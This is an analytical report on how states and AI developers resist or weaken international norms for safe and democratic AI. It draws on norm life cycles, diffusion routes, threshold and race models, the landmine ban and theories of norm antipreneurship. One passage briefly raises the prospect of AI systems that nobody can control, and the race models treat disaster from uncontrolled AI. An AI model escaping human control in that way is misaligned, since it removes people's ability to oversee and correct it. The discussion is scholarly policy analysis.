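# How rival states and AI developers can weaken shared norms for safe and democratic AI

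## What AI governance norms are, who promotes them and who resists them

AI governance norms are shared standards of proper conduct for the states and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Examples are that developers should test a powerful system before they release it, that people should be able to override a system or switch it off, and that governments should not use AI to repress their populations. International bodies, governments, companies and campaigners have promoted these standards since the late 2010s through declarations, summits, a treaty and corporate promises. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory with 154 regulatory initiatives from national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and another 166 from international organisations. Other governments and companies, and sometimes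 those that signed up to the standards, have worked to block them, weaken them or keep them from having any effect.

Political scientists largely agree that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", as *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines it. The key word is "appropriate". Norms concern what actors ought to do, so those who break them expect disapproval and usually explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the United States government, which gave reasons for continuing to use land mines in South Korea. It would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against land mines. A norm can therefore exist while powerful states break it, and their excuses are part of the evidence that it exists.

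Testing before release shows how a norm differs from a law, a technical standard and a voluntary pledge. The norm is the belief that a responsible developer tests first. A law adds a duty that authorities can enforce, as the European Union (EU) has done for some kinds of AI with its AI Act. A technical standard specifies how to build or measure something, but does not determine whether anyone must. For example, a study group at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations (UN) agency, works on benchmarking methods for AI. A voluntary pledge is a promise by a named party, who can usually withdraw it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) that have agreed to let a US government centre evaluate their models before release.

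The lines between norms, standards and law are not always clear. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky write that the standards and protocols that non-state actors set contribute to norms with a "small n", which can constrain behaviour and may reflect the values and interests of states. Some texts that are not legally binding also create expectations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich democracies, describes its recommendations as a political commitment that governments should do their best to carry out.

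Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm's life cycle in three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or organisations with strong views about proper conduct) try to persuade a first group of states. If enough of them agree, a cascade may follow, in which other governments join because they want to conform, to look legitimate abroad and to think well of themselves. With internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it, as few now debate whether women should vote. On the evidence they review, a cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so within the next twenty years. Many norms never get that far. AI norms are mostly still emerging, so they are easier to oppose now, while many other states have not adopted them either.

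### "Safe" norms and three meanings of "democratic"

Safety norms are about whether a system works as intended and stays under control. They include testing, reporting incidents, and making sure a person can intervene. Democratic norms are about what people use AI for and who gets to write the rules. The two overlap in written principles. For example, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the ability to override or decommission a misbehaving system under safety, and "human agency and oversight" under human rights and democratic values.

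A government can adopt safety norms for AI without adopting democratic ones. For example, its police could track dissidents with a face-recognition system that engineers have tested thoroughly, that logs every fault and that officers can shut off at will. Such a government has strong reason to oppose democratic norms but no particular reason to oppose safety norms.

"Democratic" is a slippery word here, because people use it in at least three senses:

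- Rights-respecting AI: governments and companies use AI in ways compatible with civil liberties, privacy and equal treatment.
- Accountable rule-making: the people whom a rule affects have a say in it, directly or through representatives, and can hold its makers to account.
- Democracy-led rules: a group of democratic states writes the rules, whatever their content and however open the process.

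Tallberg and colleagues distinguish between the outcome of AI governance and its procedure. They leave open how far current arrangements meet even a minimal democratic standard for either.

The OECD principles, the five value statements in the Recommendation, are more democratic in their authorship and content than in their procedure. Democracies led the drafting, and the text calls on AI developers and users to respect the rule of law, human rights and "democratic and human-centred values". But CIGI relays the complaint that the OECD has a narrow membership and that the Group of Seven (G7), the club of large rich democracies, dominates it. Participation is narrow in AI governance more broadly. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined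 none.

Saudi Arabia, a monarchy without national elections, has joined the OECD Recommendation on AI, according to Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. Its adherence makes the group slightly more representative of the world's governments, but it gives Saudi citizens no say in the rules. It also makes the phrase "democratic values" less informative about the governments that endorse it.

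The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 went further in the same direction. Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations to sign New Delhi AI* (2026) reports that the United States, the EU, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all endorsed its declaration. The summit also produced a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", which The New Indian Express' *88 nations endorse AI Impact Summit declaration in New Delhi* (2026) describes as a way to promote affordable access to basic AI resources. None of the declaration's seven headings mentions human rights. With such a broad list of endorsers, "democratic" had come to mean something close to "cheap and widely available", which is a reasonable goal but different from democratic governance.

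### The main efforts to build AI norms

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the most ambitious text on rights. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and its convention is the first international AI treaty meant to bind the states that join. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed.

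*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mostly as a signal. Signatories can claim credit for supporting rights-based AI rules without changing their own laws yet. They do take on one immediate duty, short of full obligation, because the general law of treaties forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it.

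The AI summits have come to put less emphasis on safety. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, governments warned in their declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By the 2025 meeting in France, the organisers had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and Chesterman writes that many attendees thought it closer to a trade show. Endorsers of the New Delhi summit's declaration backed "industry-led voluntary measures" (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026).

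The UN has sought broad participation in AI governance. Its General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

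The table lists these efforts alongside the other most important ones. REAIM (Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain) is a series of intergovernmental summits.

| Effort | Sponsor | Legal force | Standing in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | OECD | None; a political commitment | 47 adherents; latest revision May 2024 | OECD |
| AI summits | Host governments, from the UK (2023) to India (2026) | None | New Delhi declaration has 86 countries and two organisations behind it | Business Today |
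| Council of Europe AI convention | Council of Europe | Binding on parties once in force | 21 signatories, one ratification; not in force | Dutch Treaty Database |
| EU AI Act | EU | Binding law | Transparency rules in effect since August 2026; duties for high-risk systems 16 months late | Tanner and colleagues |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | None; evidence and discussion | First report and first session July 2026; next session New York, May 2027 | Tanner and colleagues |
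| REAIM military AI summits | Participating governments | None | No binding text; critics say the 2023 call to action left "responsible AI" undefined | CIGI |
| Company safety commitments | AI developers, some with a government partner | Voluntary | Five developers have pre-release testing agreements with a US government centre | Tanner and colleagues |

Only the AI Act is currently binding, and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The people who write AI norms also differ from the people whose conduct the norms address. Natorski finds that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation of these non-binding commitments, even when many companies and campaigners take part. Yet Chesterman points out that a small number of private companies make many of the decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models): what to build, how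 fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. An opponent can therefore try to influence either the governments or the companies, and may not need to influence both.

### Who resists, and for what reasons

Scholars use the term "norm antipreneur" for an actor that defends existing rules against a new norm. A holdout merely declines to adopt a norm that others have adopted. In AI, the actors in these roles are governments that compete with the United States and its allies, governments that did not help write the rules, armed forces, and the companies that build frontier models. At times they include the liberal powers, meaning the influential democracies (chiefly the United States, EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan) that have done most to promote the norms.

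Sovereignty is the objection with the widest appeal because almost any government can raise it. Governments that do so argue that each state is responsible for its own territory and should decide how to regulate and use AI there. The endorsers in New Delhi stressed respect for national sovereignty, which helps explain how so many governments could agree on one text.

Another reason for resisting AI norms is the fear that they will hold back innovation. At the UN dialogue the American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised adoption and economic growth. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers for voluntary early access to new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Companies have an obvious commercial interest in the innovation argument, and Chesterman observes that they increasingly accept regulation in theory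 while opposing any specific proposal. The argument can still be sound, as in Chesterman's example of stem-cell research, where the United States fell behind after a 2001 moratorium. His counterexample is social media, where governments did nothing about the harms for two decades.

Governments with large armed forces also have a security reason to resist norms. Sweijs and Romansky describe states weighing their moral values against the military advantage an AI application might bring. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a state that limits its own systems cannot easily check whether its rivals have done the same.

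Distrust of rules written by a few rich states stems more from who wrote them than from their content. According to the UN panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. To a country with almost none, rules for frontier models can look like rules for someone else's industry, or like a way to stop latecomers from catching up. In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This does not prove that governments oppose safety norms, but it suggests that offering help with computing and training may win over more of them than warning about risk.

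Resisting a norm is not wrong in itself. People were right to fight norms of racial superiority and imperialism, which Finnemore and Sikkink note were once powerful because some groups believed in them. They also note that no norm is bad in the eyes of its promoters. An AI norm can be mistaken too, for example if its burdens outweigh the protection it gives, or if large companies can meet it and small ones cannot. Some opponents want stricter protection than the norm would give. Sweijs and Romansky report that one camp in the military AI debate believes humanitarian and human rights law already covers these systems, and that negotiating new norms would only take attention and resources away from applying it.

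## How norms spread and how much one holdout matters

A norm's opponents and supporters both have limited resources. Where those resources have the most effect depends on how the norm spreads between actors and whether it still does any good when one of them refuses it.

### Four routes of diffusion

Students of diffusion look for decisions that depend on each other: one government acts partly because another did, and not merely because both faced the same problem. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, tried to explain how liberal economic and political policies spread around the world. They proposed four ways in which earlier adopters influence later ones:

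- Coercion: a powerful state or an international organisation forces adoption, for instance by making aid or market access depend on it.
- Competition: a government adopts a policy because its rivals for investment, customers or power have done so.
- Learning: officials look at what happened elsewhere, or in their own past, and conclude that a policy works.
- Emulation: a government copies others that it regards as its peers, with or without evidence that the policy works. E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations* notes that copying similar organisations can bring legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival.

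*Policy Diffusion* distinguishes coercion from the other three routes, in which governments watch one another but decide for themselves. In practice, the routes are hard to tell apart. A country that copies the EU's AI Act may want access to the European market, think the Act is sensible, or want to look like a modern regulator, and its officials will probably give whichever reason makes them look best.

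Opponents of a norm can use the same routes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes President Trump threatening to leave international AI agreements and pressing allies to deregulate as well, which is coercion against a norm. Competition can have the same effect if one government drops a testing rule to attract developers and its neighbours feel they must follow. The route also affects how long a government keeps a norm. A government that gave in to pressure has little reason to keep the norm once the pressure stops, whereas one that learned from an accident has its own reason to keep it. Emulation makes a norm easy both to adopt and to drop, since a government that endorsed a declaration because its peers did can abandon it when they do.

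Adopters also change the norms they adopt. In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya argues that many local beliefs belong to a legitimate order of their own, and that the people who hold them rework a foreign norm until it fits. He calls this localisation and holds that it settles more disputes over norms than outright acceptance or rejection. He therefore objects to accounts in which good global norms defeat bad local beliefs. His evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members have long promised not to interfere in each other's affairs. They adopted a European idea of shared security after turning it into a regular forum for talks, which threatened nobody's sovereignty. They rejected a norm of intervening in a member's internal crises because no reworking could make it compatible with non-interference.

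Localisation can make a norm stronger, since people defend a rule more readily when they think of it as theirs. It also lets governments take credit for a norm without being constrained by it. A reasonable test is whether the local version still forbids anything the adopter would like to do. Suppose two governments endorse human oversight of AI. One requires a police supervisor to approve every face-recognition match before an arrest. The other announces that its police already provide human oversight because they answer to the ruling party. Only the first has localised the norm, because the second uses the term without accepting any limit on how its police use AI.

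### Why an early follower can matter more than a great power

The order in which actors adopt a norm can matter more than how many are willing to adopt it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. Each person in the crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

Suppose ten AI developers, A to J, are deciding whether to test every model for dangerous abilities before release. A will do it regardless of what the others do. B will do it once one other developer has, C once two have, and so on up to J, who waits for all nine others. A adopts the norm, then B, then C, until all ten have adopted it.

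If B's threshold rises from one to two and the others stay the same, only A adopts, because B and C are both waiting for a second adopter and nobody else is willing to be it. If B's threshold stays at one but J refuses permanently, the other nine developers, A to I, still adopt. B's slight hesitation therefore reduces the number of adopters by nine, compared with one for J's permanent refusal.

An opponent who understands this will try to influence B, the early follower whose decision others are waiting for, rather than J. B can stop the norm from spreading without rejecting it, just by saying that it would like to see one more company go first. An outsider would struggle to guess what had happened, because an industry with one adopter and nine abstainers looks hostile to testing, even though every developer in it would have tested under slightly different conditions.

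The example is deliberately fragile because exactly one developer has each threshold. If B and C would both follow a single adopter, an opponent would have to hold back both, so supporters of a norm benefit from recruiting more early followers than they strictly need. The model also gives all adopters equal weight, but in practice some matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and suggest that British and French support for the landmine ban carried weight because both countries made mines. If most AI developers are waiting for the market leader, the market leader is the one to target, whatever its own threshold. Neither side can see anyone's threshold, so an opponent has to guess, and will often do best to target a respected, undecided developer.

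### Total effort and the weakest link

When nine out of ten parties adopt a norm, the benefit may be nearly as great as if all ten had, or hardly greater than if none had. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods (benefits that nobody can keep to themselves) by how countries' contributions combine. Some depend on everyone's total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a country that refuses to cut its emissions leaves a gap in proportion to how much it emits. Others depend on the weakest participant. Smallpox could return to every country as long as it survived in one, so eradication depended on the last places with cases.

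AI accidents lie somewhere between these types. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year if it complies with safety norms and a 10% chance if it does not. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose also that an accident at one developer doesn't change the chance of an accident at another. We can then find the chance of a year without accidents by multiplying together each developer's chance of avoiding one. If all ten comply, that is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one accident. With one holdout, it is 0.99⁹ × 0.9, or 82.2%, which leaves a 17.8% chance.

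| Holdouts among ten developers | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Average number of accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 17.8% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 43.8% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.00 |

If a single accident could be a worldwide disaster, the middle column matters most, and there one holdout nearly doubles the risk. That developer alone accounts for more than half of the expected accidents. But the other nine developers' efforts still greatly reduce the risk, which would rise from 17.8% to 65.1% if they gave up because of the holdout. AI safety would be a pure weakest-link problem, like smallpox eradication, only if the holdout were much more dangerous than this one.

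Accidents become more likely over a longer period, even among developers that comply. Over ten years, a lone holdout has a 65.1% chance of causing an accident, and ten fully compliant developers have a 63.4% chance of at least one among them. On these numbers, compliance mostly postpones accidents, which is valuable if people use the time to reduce each compliant developer's 1% annual risk.

The independence assumption is probably false. Developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so one unnoticed flaw could cause accidents at several of them. If each developer's own risk stays the same, this clustering makes a year with at least one accident less likely, but a year with several accidents more likely. Another kind of dependence is more worrying for supporters of a norm, because if a holdout gains customers by skipping tests, others may do the same and move the whole industry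 down the table.

A democratic norm against harms that stay within a country's borders generally survives a holdout much better than a safety norm does. Suppose ten governments consider a norm against using face recognition to track peaceful critics, and nine adopt it. Critics in those nine countries have almost all the protection they would have had under universal adoption. People in the tenth country have none, which is a serious loss for them but does not undo anyone else's gain. There are exceptions, such as exiles whom their home government tracks abroad.

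### Is restraint pointless while a rival refuses it?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He traces its influence on policy since 2022 and finds it on both sides of the Pacific. Companies use it too. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and some developers have put clauses in their own safety policies that let them relax safeguards if a rival does. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

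1. The rival will refuse restraint whatever anyone else does.
2. Restraint slows down those who adopt it by enough to matter.
3. The rival can turn the time it gains into a lasting lead.
4. The rival's systems will cause the feared harm anyway, so restraint elsewhere prevents little of it.
5. A victory for the rival would be worse than the extra danger that comes from racing.

If all five are true, restraint has a cost and no benefit.

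It is usually unclear whether a rival will refuse a norm no matter what others do. The rival may have no threshold, like J in the example, or it may be waiting to see how others act. If it is waiting, refusing first guarantees the result everyone feared. When Washington cites Beijing's ambitions as a reason to deregulate, it gives Beijing the same reason. Still, the assumption that a rival will refuse regardless is hard to dismiss where secrecy keeps governments from checking on each other, as with military AI, though better verification would weaken that assumption.

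How much a norm slows a developer depends on the norm. A few weeks of testing before release must slow a developer less than a promise never to build a certain kind of system, so an argument that treats them alike is incomplete. Abiri reports companies saying that well-designed governance streamlines their work, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation comes from environmental policy, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both were new to the car market, so their example does little to reassure established firms that fear falling behind.

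Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which is evidence against the premise that a lead will last. If a lead disappears in about a year, giving up safety for it is a large sacrifice. But the evidence doesn't refute the premise, because benchmark scores leave out parts of a lead, such as access to chips, and past catch-up may not continue. A small lead could also grow if AI systems become good enough to speed up AI research itself.

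In the illustrative numbers above, even with only two developers, one developer's restraint removes nearly half of the risk when the other refuses to comply. The yearly chance of at least one accident is 19% if neither complies, 10.9% if one does, and 2% if both do. The claim that the harm will come anyway is therefore wrong in this example, though it would be right if the rival were responsible for almost all of the danger to begin with.

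The remaining question is whether losing the race would be worse than running it dangerously. Abiri argues that deregulation makes even the winner less secure because it exposes countries first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to wider access to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control. People who accept this argument may still prefer to race dangerously if they think a rival's victory would be terrible enough. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explicitly includes that preference in a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

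Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. An *e* of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, and an *e* of 1 means it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

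When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can concede or overtake. Conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking requires a safety level just below *s* minus the leader's advantage, and is worth about that amount. Conceding is at least as good as long as *s* is no higher than the advantage divided by *e*, so the leader picks exactly that level, capped at 1. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The chance of disaster falls to 40% if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.3 or less. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity leads to certain disaster.

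In the same model, one-sided restraint can make disaster much less likely. Suppose that the leader, still 0.3 ahead and with enmity at 1, binds itself to full safety. The trailing team can now win with a safety level just under 0.7, and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster drops from 70% to about 30%, but the leader loses the race, and a team that regards losing as equal to disaster will not accept that outcome. The drop in risk also depends on the rival fearing disaster as much as everyone else does. A rival that thinks the technology harmless would choose less safety and undo much of the benefit.

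Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualify this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The more a small lead improves those odds, the more decisive they call the race, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information can reduce the danger if teams discover they are far apart and stop racing, or increase it if they discover they are close and cut more corners. The shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems could therefore lower or raise the danger. If leads do not last, there is less to win by racing, but both models predict the most corner-cutting when the contest is close.

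These models describe a single race with a clear finish, which no one has observed. They are useful for showing what the slogan leaves out. A government that says restraint is pointless usually means that restraining itself alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. That is a reason to make restraint conditional on what rivals do, or to start with norms that slow development only a little.

### The landmine ban as a test

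The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a good test of how much holdouts matter because the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), six non-governmental organisations founded the campaign in 1992, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997. Egypt and Iran still object that governments negotiated it outside the UN. By mid-2025 the treaty had 166 members, and 94 of them had finished destroying their stocks, which totalled more than 55 million mines.

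The great powers were in J's position, since other states went ahead without waiting for them. The type of harm also helped, because mines mostly kill and injure people in the country where they lie. A government that clears its own land therefore protects its population whatever Russia or China does. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 32 members have cleared all known contamination since 1999.

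The ban also seems to have influenced countries that stayed out. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, more than 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines and as many as 40 have stopped, including four non-members: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. At least 70 armed groups, which cannot sign the treaty, have promised not to use mines. In the UN General Assembly's yearly vote on the treaty, support grew from 142 states in 1997 to 173 in 2024, and no state voted against it until 2023. Cuba, India, Pakistan and others evidently feel they should explain why they haven't joined, and say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs.

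It is harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. Its restraint has also been easy to reverse. In November 2024 the Biden administration announced a transfer of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, against its own 2022 policy. The Trump administration has since lifted other limits, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Among countries outside the treaty, the norm seems to have worked best on governments that had no pressing use for mines.

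Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon joined in the meantime, and Human Rights Watch put the membership at 162 in November 2026, while Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counted 35 states outside the treaty. The overall loss is small, but all five countries that left belong to the EU and NATO, and until 2025 every EU member was in the treaty. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

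The countries that left the mine ban treaty had reasons worth considering. Russia invaded a neighbour, uses mines on a huge scale, and never accepted the ban. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines points out that Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving in January 2024, and that Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was no current military need to leave. When Finland's prime minister announced his country's plans to leave, he said it faced no immediate military threat. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and criticised the exits. A dangerous neighbour outside the treaty evidently gives a government a reason to leave but doesn't force it to.

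States may also be more willing to leave a treaty once enough others are leaving. Four ministers jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025, and Finland followed two weeks later, less than six months after it joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming support for the treaty. States that leave together share the blame, and the campaign describes the public reaction of other members as "relatively muted". However, the timing does not prove that the five states influenced one another, since they were all reacting to the same war.

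Ukraine instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ends, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its negotiators rejected a proposal in 1997 to allow it during conflicts with non-members, according to Responsible Statecraft. Austria, France, the United Kingdom and other members have objected. They worry that a rule of war means little if a government can suspend it during a war. Lebanon, by contrast, joined in May 2026, in the middle of a conflict, though its government had for years cited the security situation as a reason to stay out, as Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports. Its neighbours Israel and Syria still have not joined.

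The landmine ban spread without the great powers, and campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite it as proof that a norm can do so. But most members of the ban had not given up much. Latvia's commander said in 2024 that his forces had "far more efficient and modern weapon systems" than mines, and Finland's armed forces said in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. Few governments think they could easily replace the most capable AI models. Norms that restrict those models will therefore face from the start the kind of security objection that led the first members to leave the mine ban only after 28 years.

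## Three ways to resist a new norm: argument, procedure and action

The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to justify leaving to allies that stayed. Opposing a norm before it has spread is easier, because the existing rules already suit the opponent and reformers have to justify the change. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) reserves the term "norm antipreneur" for those who defend an entrenched status quo. Bloomfield considers a status quo entrenched if treaties, court precedents and voting procedures support it, or if states have acted in line with it for a very long time.

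Bloomfield wanted to correct a bias. Scholars had mostly studied norms that spread, usually liberal ones, which made it look as if resistance fails. He attaches no blame to resisting a norm, which anyone can do.

He places four roles on a spectrum. Pure entrepreneurs want a new norm and largely agree on its content. Competitor entrepreneurs also want change but dispute the details. In 2011, for example, Brazil proposed refinements to the Responsibility to Protect (R2P), the norm that other states should act to stop mass atrocities if a government fails to protect its population. Creative resisters accept small changes to protect the rest of the status quo. After the 2008 financial crisis, accounting firms and credit rating agencies did this by promoting religious and environmental investment products, while global banks fought new regulation outright. The eventual reforms changed little.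 Pure antipreneurs deny that any change is needed.

An actor can go from defending an established norm to challenging one without changing its position. Until 1982 Japan and Norway were defending the old norm that whaling was acceptable. The voting rules of the International Whaling Commission helped them, since changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling overcame this by recruiting friendly states. Membership rose from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when the commission cut the commercial quota to zero. The three-quarters rule has protected the ban ever since. When Bloomfield wrote, the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, so Japan would have needed about 89 more allies to overturn the ban. He estimated about 45, but each recruit also raises the total number of votes, so 45 would give Japan only two-thirds.

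Antipreneurs have other advantages. Promoters of a norm must show both that the present rules do harm and that the new norm would do better, so an opponent can win by defeating either claim. Bloomfield also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people seldom give up an idea unless it fails catastrophically, and often keep a failed one if they have no credible replacement. States can often refuse an international court's jurisdiction, which makes it hard for promoters to collect the precedents that would strengthen a new norm. Opponents also benefit from small delays, which add up. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, tried to create a post of special adviser on R2P and to expand a related office, and opponents on the General Assembly's budget committee delayed him until 2010.

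Only some of this applies to AI. Opponents of testing before release have no old treaty to defend. But companies have mostly been free to release what they like, so promoters of a testing norm still have to win both arguments, and the second is hard to win while the norm is largely untried. A serious accident might help them more than another summit would, but it could also hurt them if the model involved had passed its tests.

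### Contestation, cheating and sabotage

Bower and Lantis (2023), in *Contesting the heavens*, distinguish antipreneurship from contestation, in which actors want to clarify, modify or replace a norm. An antipreneur wants to keep the existing norm as it is, and argues to block the proposed alternative rather than improve it. Bower and Lantis also count actors as antipreneurs only if they act openly. A state that secretly ignores a norm may harm it, but cannot show other states that agreement is missing.

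The political scientist Andrea Schneiker has applied the term "norm sabotage" to international politics. Unlike ordinary rule-breakers, norm saboteurs intend to damage the norm, and the norms they target are already well established. Postema (2022), in *Constitutional Norms*, similarly distinguishes people who sabotage the unwritten rules that officials and politicians follow from people who merely infringe them.

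Take the norm that developers test models before release. A company that campaigns against it while it is still a proposal is an antipreneur. A company that wants the norm to cover only the largest models is contesting it, and one that claims to have run tests it never ran is cheating. If the norm becomes law, a minister who dislikes it can sabotage it by leaving the testing agency without staff.

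### How each strategy works

Bloomfield wrote more about who resists new norms than about how they do it. Bower and Lantis describe three strategies for resisting them, which they call rhetorical, procedural and behavioural.

Rhetorical resistance often begins by denying that there is a problem. If that isn't enough, the antipreneur raises technical objections to the proposed norm or questions its sponsors' motives. It may also break the link that promoters have made between the new norm and one people already accept. In Bloomfield's example, activists promoted global labour standards to protect vulnerable workers. Their opponents, mainly in developing countries, linked the subject to free trade and imperialism instead, and called the standards a new form of protectionism. An antipreneur may also be deliberately vague and never say what it would accept, so that the other side has no stated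 position to work from.

These arguments only have to deny the new norm political support, and they can do that without changing anyone's mind. Bower and Lantis therefore require only that the claims be diplomatic in form and at least broadly plausible.

Procedural resistance uses the rules of the forum. An antipreneur can try to keep the talks in a body with few members, or in one that decides by consensus, where a single refusal can block agreement. It will then oppose moving the subject elsewhere. China, Russia and the United States have long insisted on consensus bodies for arms control, and opposed the more open negotiations that produced the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. An antipreneur can also vote no or withhold its consent. Procedural resistance works only where the rules make change difficult, but it requires very little power in those forums. From 2009,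 for example, Pakistan blocked the work programme of the UN Conference on Disarmament. The UN talks on autonomous weapons also run by consensus.

A state can resist a new norm through confrontational or conciliatory action. It may openly do what the norm would forbid before the norm is established, for instance by developing a weapon that others want to ban. This signals opposition and makes later regulation harder, because the weapon now exists. Or it may offer a small concession, such as a voluntary limit, to weaken support for a stricter proposal. Both approaches work best when everybody understands what the current norm allows and what the new one would forbid, since otherwise the meaning of the act is unclear.

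Bower and Lantis expect these forms of resistance to succeed more often when the existing norm is embedded in dense institutions. They also expect powerful states to resist more effectively, though these states can still fail. Antipreneurs usually combine the strategies, and they have to keep resisting because blocked proposals tend to come back.

### The United States and weapons in space

Bower and Lantis based their account on American diplomacy on space weapons. They read every US statement on the subject in three UN forums from 2000 onwards, together with key Chinese and Russian documents, and their history covers events up to 2022.

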